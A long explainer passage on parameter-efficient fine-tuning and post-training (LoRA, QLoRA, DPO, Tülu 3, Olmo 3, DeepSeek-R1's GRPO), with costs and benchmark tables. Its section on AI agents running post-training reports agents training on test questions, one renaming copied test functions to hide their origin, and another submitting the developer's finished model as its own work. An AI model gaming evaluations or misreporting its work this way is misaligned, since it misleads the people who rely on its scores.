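For 65 billion parameters that comes to 780 GB, the capacity of ten H100s. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure as a minimum for the largest LLaMA, without itemising it. Other recipes need more or less memory. Keeping a second copy of the weights at 32 bits raises the count to 16 bytes per parameter. The 3.25 terabytes that Solaiman and colleagues report for the largest Llama 3.1 works out at 8 bytes per parameter. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradients, and these grow with the amount of text in each step.

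Ten of the twelve bytes are there only because the parameter is going to change.

### LoRA: training a small correction

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from earlier evidence that a model can learn a new task while moving in far fewer dimensions than it has parameters. They guessed that ΔW could be simple too, so they froze W and wrote the change as a product of two thin matrices:

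W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The user picks the rank r, which is much smaller than d or k. BA has the same shape as W but is a sum of only r simple patterns. Each row of A picks out one direction in the input, and the matching column of B sets what to add to the output when the input points that way. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form an adapter.

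The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by r keeps the early updates about the same size at any rank, so someone who changes the rank can mostly keep the same learning rate (the size of each training step). A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts exactly as its developer released it.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, the LoRA matrices A and B have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072 trainable values, or 0.78% of the original number. Only these values need gradients and optimiser state.

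On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. Nearly all of that 350 GB is the frozen model, stored at 2 bytes per parameter. An adapter of rank 4 on two of the matrices in each layer took up 35 MB. Hu and colleagues point out that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 as one base model plus 100 adapters would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. After training, the user can add BA into W so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

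### QLoRA: storing the frozen model in 4 bits

With LoRA alone, the frozen weights of the largest LLaMA model would still take up 130 GB, too much for any single graphics card of the time. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington shrank these weights by rounding them coarsely. Such rounding would erase the tiny updates that training makes to a parameter, but frozen weights aren't updated.

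Four bits can distinguish 16 values. QLoRA takes the weights in blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value so that every weight lies between −1 and 1, and replaces each weight with the nearest of 16 fixed levels. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25, and the program stores the index of the nearest level. To recover the approximate weight, it looks up the level and multiplies it by 0.08.

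Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero. The format, called NormalFloat, therefore places its levels closer together near zero, so that each level gets about the same number of weights. In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, this preserved the ability to predict text much better than evenly spaced levels did.

Storing a 32-bit scaling constant for every 64 weights would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses the constants too, to an average of 0.127 bits per weight. This saves about 3 GB on the largest model. The frozen weights then take about 33.5 GB, which leaves enough room on a 48 GB card for the adapters, their optimiser state and the activations. If an unusually long passage would overflow the card's memory, the program temporarily moves optimiser state into the computer's main memory.

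During training, the program converts each matrix back to 16 bits whenever a multiplication uses it. The gradients pass through the frozen weights to reach the adapters, which stay at 16 bits. The adapters take little memory. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA they took 26 MB, against 5,048 MB for the 4-bit model. The team could therefore add adapters to every matrix in each layer, and found that this was necessary to match full fine-tuning. LoRA fell short with the usual setting of the day, which adapted only two matrices per layer.

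The team ran both LoRA and full fine-tuning only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the evidence for the abstract's claim that QLoRA preserves the performance of full fine-tuning stops there. At 7 billion, LoRA on every layer matched full fine-tuning on Alpaca's data, while the comparisons on standard benchmarks went up to 3 billion. From 7 to 65 billion, the team compared 4-bit LoRA with 16-bit LoRA, and the two averaged 53.1 and 53.0 on MMLU, a multi-subject exam. This is good evidence that 4-bit storage doesn't reduce performance, but it can't show whether LoRA does, and the team acknowledges in the paper's limitations section that the question was open for the two largest models.

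### Guanaco against ChatGPT

The team used QLoRA to train Guanaco, a family of chatbots based on LLaMA. The 65-billion-parameter version took 24 hours to train on one professional card, and the 33-billion version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card. The training data was about 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. Open Assistant's rules barred contributors from using GPT models, so Guanaco avoided Alpaca's problem with OpenAI's terms.

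With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest Guanaco model got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the 80 Vicuna questions, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. This figure is the average across two answer orders. Guanaco got 101.9% when its answer came first in the judge's prompt and 96.7% when ChatGPT's did, because GPT-4 gave higher scores to whichever answer came first.

Human raters did little to settle the matter. On single questions, GPT-4 agreed only weakly with their majority (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and the raters agreed only moderately with one another (0.42). They ranked the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco third of eight systems, slightly above the 33-billion version and far above ChatGPT, while GPT-4 ranked it last. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 placed ChatGPT slightly ahead of the largest Guanaco. Dettmers and colleagues were open about most of this,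 and they warned in the same abstract that reports the 99.3% that chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy.

MMLU gives a better idea of what the fine-tuning added. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4 before it and 62.2 after. Guanaco's worst subject was mathematics, and when the team had it factorise 1833, it called the number prime and then gave a list of factors that multiply to 306. (The paper's own correction, 3 × 17 × 43, is wrong as well. That is 2,193, and the factors are 3, 13 and 47.)

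### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Chat quality is an easy test for an adapter. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tried harder material, code and mathematics, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and used ranks of 16, 64 and 256. In one set of runs they continued the model's pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and in the other they fine-tuned it on questions with answers, in sets of 73 million tokens (code) and 103 million (mathematics), which they repeated up to 16 times. The best scores, in per cent, were:

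| Training data | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning on the small datasets but fell behind on the large ones, where full fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens of code did roughly as well as LoRA on 20 billion. Rank also mattered a good deal. On the programming questions, LoRA scored 35.8 at rank 16 and 41.7 at rank 64, both commonly used ranks, after four passes over the data. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, so the assumption that ΔW has low rank does not hold for hard material.

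A model fine-tuned with LoRA also tends to forget less of what it knew before. After training on the programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the rank-64 version averaged 50.9%. This is partly because LoRA had learned less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA still forgets less when both methods have fitted the new task equally well, although it can forget more at high learning rates. Even so, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model with a plain adapter still lost a substantial part of its earlier skill. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

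*LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports the most favourable results for LoRA. The company tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with data from Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then slowed, and those with the lowest ranks slowed soonest. Adapters had to cover all the layers, and the best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA also did worse when each training step covered a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't fix that.

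Thinking Machines attributes the slowing to limited capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama has some 700 million parameters, so it could hold about 1.4 billion bits. That is plenty for 100 million tokens of questions and answers but far too little for 20 billion tokens of code, which fits the table above. Capacity doesn't explain every result, though. By the same estimate, a rank-64 adapter had ample room for the 73 million tokens of programming questions, yet it fell eight points short. The two studies also used different measures. Thinking Machines mostly compared losses in its fine-tuning runs, while Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems, and a small difference in loss may hide a larger one in the number of working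 programs.

The capacity argument is much stronger for reinforcement learning. A model that gets one score at the end of each attempt learns roughly one bit from it, however long the attempt was. In the company's runs on MATH, a Llama model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment. With Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems, adapters of different ranks again progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning.

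Thinking Machines began selling a LoRA service the following month, so it had a commercial interest in the answer. But outsiders can check the work, because Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce it with free software.

Research from 2026 mostly supports the result for reinforcement learning but is more cautious about the rest. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls LoRA surprisingly competitive there, even at minimal ranks. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model on its own attempts with guidance on every token, a rank-128 adapter used about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning and reached 97.8% of its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems, a gap of less than one question out of 30. The same paper cites a 13% lag for LoRA in ordinary fine-tuning on large datasets. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) warns that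 many older claims of parity came from researchers who picked their best checkpoint using the same test set on which they reported its score, and who rarely tested for statistical significance.

LoRA reduces computation less than it reduces memory. Full fine-tuning involves three equal shares of arithmetic, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA skips the share that computes the gradient of W, which leaves slightly over two thirds of the arithmetic per token. However, it may need more steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found that, on a model of 0.6 billion parameters, a rank-8 adapter took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning and used 95% as much computation in total, though it compared only a single run of each.

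### Renting the hardware

In 2023, one graphics card was enough to fine-tune one of the largest open models. Since then, open-weight models have grown much faster than the memory on these cards. Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them would require 18 H100s before any training began. A small team that wants to adapt a model that large has to rent the hardware.

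With Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, the customer writes the training program and supplies the data, and the company runs the cluster. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a customer can switch from a small model to one with 235 billion parameters by changing one line of text. Because LoRA leaves the base model unchanged, many customers' adapters can share one running copy of it. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, the models on offer include Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek V3.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Kimi K2, and customers can download what they have trained. The company later added its own model, Inkling, and the aggregator LLM Reference lists a smaller Inkling 2 Mini from November 2026.

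Tinker charges by the token. According to Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026), training Qwen3 8B has cost $0.44 per million tokens since July 2026, up from $0.40. At that price, one pass over a dataset the size of Alpaca's (about 10 million tokens) would cost $4.40, and one over a dataset the size of Tülu 3's (about half a billion) would cost $220. Huynh estimates that Tinker charges two to four times the price of the computing alone for small models, but is better value for large ones. He was writing for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison. Using a model costs extra. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Inkling at $1.00 per million tokens read and $4.05 per million written.

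The company's showcase customer is the investment firm Bridgewater, which trained Qwen3-235B to pick out financial news and analysis that its investors would want. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* reports that the trained model was 84.7% accurate across six such tasks, compared with 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Bridgewater's test was private and the claim comes from the seller, but it is plausible because GPT-5.5 had no training in what Bridgewater's investors care about.

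### Small specialists on a modest card

Instead of renting a cluster, one can pick a smaller model. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine open-weight models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered tasks an office might automate, such as extracting e-mail addresses, sorting messages by urgency and applying a simple rule. An answer counted only if it was the correct letter and nothing else. He then adapted some of the models with 4-bit storage and a LoRA variant called DoRA, within the limits of an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre card, and tested them on 108 held-back questions.

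| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | 65.7 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.4 | 89.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 46.3 | 72.2 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 35.2 | 45.4 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 25.9 | 31.5 |

The gains are large, but the test design favoured the trained models. A script built all 1,085 questions from 158 stems, so most of the stems in the test had very likely appeared in training, and the models may partly have learned the templates. With only 108 test questions, the top score could be anywhere from 86 to 96. Performance on some kinds of question got worse after training. Cersosimo claims only that such models can do narrow, structured jobs, and the study includes no frontier model for comparison. The same procedure and data did little for the two smallest models (bottom rows), which had less existing ability to build on.

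### What stays expensive

Adapters make it cheap to specialise an existing model, but someone still has to train that model, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Doubleword's *Inkling* reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on more than 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, the final training run took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost some $22 million at the efficiency and prices of Olmo 3.

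Getting good data may be harder for a small team than training the model. Guanaco depended on conversations that Open Assistant's contributors had written and checked. In Dettmers and colleagues' tests, those 9,000 examples made a far better chatbot than 450,000 from FLAN v2, a collection of academic tasks, although FLAN v2 produced better results on MMLU. So a team needs examples that resemble its own problem. Bridgewater could draw on its investors' judgement, but a firm without such people would have little to train on, even if it could afford the training.

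Serving a very large model also costs about the same with an adapter as without one. All 975 billion of Inkling's parameters, not just the active ones, have to be in memory, which requires at least seven H100s at 4 bits per parameter. A team that can't afford those depends on a hosting company, which can stop offering the model. Doubleword stopped hosting Inkling on 30 October 2026 and recommended that customers switch to an Nvidia model, but an adapter trained for Inkling would not work on it.

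## Alignment without a reward model: DPO and the published recipes

LoRA and QLoRA made it possible to fine-tune a model on a single graphics card, but fine-tuning on examples was only part of what made ChatGPT good to use. OpenAI had also trained its models on people's judgements of which answer was better. This required hired labellers and several models running at once, which few groups outside the large companies could manage. In May 2023 a Stanford team published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces most of this process with one loss function.

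### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard account of the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and their answers.

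For some 33,000 prompts the contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). If y_w is the answer that a person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the reward model puts the chance of that choice at

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

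The last step used a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The language model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. A third model, the value model, estimates what score to expect. If the answer scores higher than the estimate, training makes its tokens more likely, and otherwise less likely. PPO limits how far one update can move a probability, because a large step based on a few noisy scores can ruin the model. The program also subtracts a penalty from the score for drift away from a fourth model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. Without the penalty, the language model tends to find text that the reward model overrates.

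By the earlier count of 12 bytes for each parameter in training and 2 for each frozen one, four models of 8 billion parameters need 224 GB, compared with 96 GB for ordinary full fine-tuning. The computation was modest, since OpenAI put the reinforcement learning for its largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6% of the 3,640 it had used to pretrain GPT-3. The labour and the skill to keep a training loop with four models stable were harder to find. But the results were good enough that the contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

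### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of that last step. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the frozen copy. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised.

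For any given reward, this problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. The best model therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

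Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every text that could be written. But solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the formula for a person's choice uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π\* leaves a loss for each pair of answers:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

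DPO removes the reward model and the value model, and the language model no longer has to generate text during training. Training needs only the preference pairs, the model and its frozen copy, which take 112 GB in the example above. Computing the frozen copy's probabilities beforehand reduces this to 96 GB.

Suppose we use DPO with β = 0.1 to train a model on the question that Alpaca got wrong, the capital of Tanzania. The starting model gives "Dodoma" a log-probability of −12 and "Dar es Salaam" −10, so the wrong answer is about seven times as likely. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. After some training steps, the log-probabilities are −11 and −14. The right answer has gained 1 and the wrong one has lost 4, so the bracket is 5, σ(0.1 × 5) is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. "Dodoma" is now about 20 times as likely as "Dar es Salaam".

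Suppose the values had ended at −13 and −18 instead. The bracket would be 7 and the loss 0.40, which is lower still, even though the right answer would have become *less* likely than it was at the start. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the lost probability can go to a third answer that nobody has judged.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive how the gap changes over a long training run. If the labels are consistent, the gap never stops growing, but its growth keeps slowing. If a share ε of the labels is reversed, the gap settles at (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 29 for β = 0.1 and ε = 5%. A rival loss called IPO aims at a fixed gap from the outset. The theory covers two answers at a time and needs one fitted constant to match real training, but its predictions held on five families of models.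 Xu and colleagues also observe that practitioners choose among these losses largely by trial and error, and that a method that does well on one model can collapse on another. Although DPO is cheap to run, its users still need to be able to recognise when training has gone wrong.

### Preferences without paid labellers

DPO still needs pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, and in 2023 developers began to get those labels from a stronger model. Zephyr, a model from a team at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, made this approach popular (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, on about 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT. They then applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models and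 GPT-4's scores for them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. Training took a few hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten, Zephyr got 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, ten times the size and trained on more than a million human comparisons, got 6.86, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 7.94. GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, so Zephyr was in effect trained to match the tastes of the model that scored it. Zephyr trailed the larger models in mathematics and code. The team also reported that removing the built-in refusals from the training data raised the MT-Bench score and left the model likely to produce problematic text on request.

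*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2025) describes one later method, which instead uses the stronger model to correct the faulty parts of a losing answer. The corrected answer becomes the winner and closely resembles the loser, and training gives more weight to the tokens that differ. The student therefore gets a more precise signal about what was wrong, and Jiang reports better results than plain DPO in question-answering and mathematics.

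### Where DPO falls short

Ordinary DPO uses pairs collected before training starts. As the model changes, it begins to produce answers unlike any in those pairs, and DPO has no way to score them, whereas PPO uses a reward model to score each new answer. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO performed better than DPO on every task tested, including hard programming contests.

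*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) also found that PPO did better than DPO, but by at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general use. Better preference data raised scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. On these figures, a small team would do better to improve its data and keep DPO, the simpler method. Meta also chose DPO for Llama 3, even for the 405-billion-parameter model, after finding that it took less computation than PPO and produced models that followed instructions better.

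Some evidence also suggests that DPO's weakness comes from training on a fixed collection of pairs rather than from its loss. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had the model write fresh answers during training and built new pairs from them. DPO on these pairs did about as well as GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind many reasoning models, and both did far better than DPO on a fixed collection. But generating fresh pairs takes more computation, which removes part of DPO's appeal.

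### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The fullest published recipes use DPO first and then reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI set the pattern in November 2024 with *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues), which trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages. The first was fine-tuning on about 940,000 prompts with answers. The second was DPO on several hundred thousand pairs of answers, including some from the Tülu model itself, with GPT-4o as the judge. The third was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing an answer of a certain length. The final fine-tuning run took six hours on 32 H100s for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 hours on 64 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model. At $2 per GPU-hour, those runs would cost about $380 and $6,400.

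On the institute's own set of tests, the larger model beat Meta's official Llama 3.1 assistant, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The last two were the cheap closed models at the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model would fare against GPT-4o or the larger Claude. Still, at least by these tests, a non-profit had post-trained Meta's base model better than Meta had, and it had published the data and code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) then applied much the same recipe to the institute's own base models and reported results competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

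Olmo 3, a year later, keeps the three stages for both its ordinary assistant and its reasoning version. The preference stage changed most. It follows a method called Delta Learning, which does without a judge: the preferred answer comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, in this case a large and a very small Qwen 3. Ettinger and colleagues report that such pairs improved the model's reasoning beyond what fine-tuning alone could achieve. Their results for the reasoning version, next to the previous generation and Alibaba's model of the same size, are as follows:

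| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 |

The published recipe had roughly caught up with a good open-weight model of its size. It was ahead in mathematics and instruction following and behind in science and code. Ettinger and colleagues compare it only with open models, but GPT-5's score on AIME 2025 gives a rough idea of the distance to closed ones. OpenAI reported that score, 94.6%, in August 2025, four months before Olmo 3.1 came out. Closed models have improved considerably since then, so judged by Olmo 3.1, the fullest published recipe was more than a year behind the frontier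 by late 2026.

The first version of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which comes to about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took nine of those days. For the fine-tuning stage, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At the same rate, each run costs about $18,000 and all four cost about $74,000. Another team can rely on the best setting only if it starts from the same base model. Ettinger and colleagues say the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is too undeveloped to predict the right settings, so a team has to find them by experiment for each base model.

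Even the order of the stages is not settled. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), of the three base models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage, the two Olmo generations use DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another fully open model, uses it after. One experimental line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### Can an AI agent supply the expertise?

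A team without experienced researchers might hand these experiments to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and search the web by itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In each task, an agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a small base model's score on one benchmark, with no starter code or data. The 28 tasks paired four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical advice. Each task cost up to $30 in GPU time, plus the charge for the agent.

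The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching a base model to put its answer in the expected format. When Rank and colleagues gave the base models a few worked examples in the prompt instead of further training, the models scored 18.1%, which more than half of the agents failed to beat. Nearly every agent relied on fine-tuning with examples. The researchers found a single use of DPO, and only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning.

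Agents did beat the developers on narrow targets. One using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also has to perform well on other tasks. The same agent had trained on the test questions in some of its other attempts at this benchmark. Runs that an automated judge caught cheating were given the base model's score, so the 89% is valid only if the judge didn't miss any cheating in that run.

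Scores rose quickly during 2026. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for one of the four base models, Qwen3 4B. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5 with that model, compared with 44.8 for Alibaba's own version. The agent's version was better at calling functions (93.5 to 84.0) but far worse at creative writing (13.6 to 49.2).

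*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the practical obstacles. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents shared their results, had eight GPUs each, and could use working starter code and a pool of public data from which the team had removed test questions. They had to turn Qwen3 4B into one general assistant without help from any other model. After 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, their model scored 67.3 on six tests, compared with 66.5 for the assistant that Alibaba released in July 2025. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know about, it scored 48.2 to Alibaba's 47.9. These leads are too small to mean much, and Alibaba's model was slightly ahead under the settings used during the campaign, but even matching it is remarkable.

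This was one campaign on a small model. The agents were not fully independent, because they still learned indirectly from the stronger models that had written much of the public data. They combined known methods in a new way. All four settled on the same collection of reasoning examples within an hour and tried few alternatives after that. They checked the format and length of their data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were right.

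*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and likewise found that agents reliably carry out a chosen strategy and that the main constraint lies elsewhere. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several attempts to improve on this by giving agents a more structured way of working. It also adds practice tasks from which a model can learn how to do post-training.

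For a team without expertise, cheating is the more awkward problem. Rank and colleagues counted 23 cases in which agents had trained on test material. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, which hid their origin. After several failed attempts, an agent using Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. A researcher would probably suspect such results, but someone who used an agent because they couldn't do the work themselves might see only a good score.

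### Who can repeat the recipes

A competent engineer with a few thousand dollars can now run a published recipe on the model it was written for, at least up to 8 billion parameters. *Athanor* suggests that agents can also do a good part of the work of finding a recipe at 4 billion parameters. Finding one at the scale of Olmo 3 still takes an institution. The Olmo 3 report lists 67 people, 30 of them core contributors, and they had a cluster of a thousand GPUs. They kept the cost down by developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then moving it quickly to the large model.

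The data is free to download, but its makers relied on other companies' models throughout: ChatGPT and GPT-4 for Zephyr, GPT-4o for Tülu 3, and Qwen for Olmo 3. DPO cut the labour of alignment largely because GPT-4 could replace the contractors. A team that wanted to align a model to the preferences of its own users, such as nurses or Swahili speakers, could not assume that GPT-4's judgements would match those preferences and would have to collect judgements from people.

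The leading laboratories publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Meta described at length how it post-trained Llama 3, but did not release the human preference data it used. Zhou and colleagues note that even open reports usually give only the final recipe and not the failed experiments that led to it, so each newcomer has to repeat some of those experiments. Closed companies can also learn from what millions of customers ask, rate and correct, and a small team could not reproduce that data even with the recipe.

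## DeepSeek-R1 and the cheap reasoning models of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. OpenAI had launched its first o1 model only four months earlier and had not published its training method. DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September, and its supplement gave the training cost as $294,000.

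Tülu 3's training had ended with a short round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. DeepSeek made this the main stage of training and ran it for much longer on a much larger model.

### Training on checkable answers

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The team first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model, without fine-tuning it on worked examples. The reinforcement learning used 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 problems in logic.

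A program compared each final answer with the known answer, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward of 1 or 0. A second reward, with the same weight, went to attempts that put the working and the answer between the right markers. Nothing scored the working. The team left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether they are right. For the problems it kept, the team also avoided reward models, since a model trained against one for long tends to learn to exploit its flaws. In one run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

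The estimate that PPO takes from its value model is hard to make for long reasoning, because the model in training may reverse itself several pages later. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier paper, replaces the estimate with a comparison. The model makes G attempts at the same problem, and attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

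Suppose that the model makes four attempts and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right attempt scores 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each of those would have scored only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every attempt equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the signal depends on the group's size, the spread of its rewards and even the convention for the standard deviation. (Dividing by three instead of four in the variance would turn 1.73 into 1.5.)

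Training then makes every token of a positively scored attempt more likely and every token of a negatively scored one less likely. All the tokens in an attempt share one score, so training on a correct attempt also reinforces any pointless detour in it. Like PPO, GRPO limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a frozen copy of the model. DeepSeek kept the penalty small and replaced the frozen copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model move far from its starting point.

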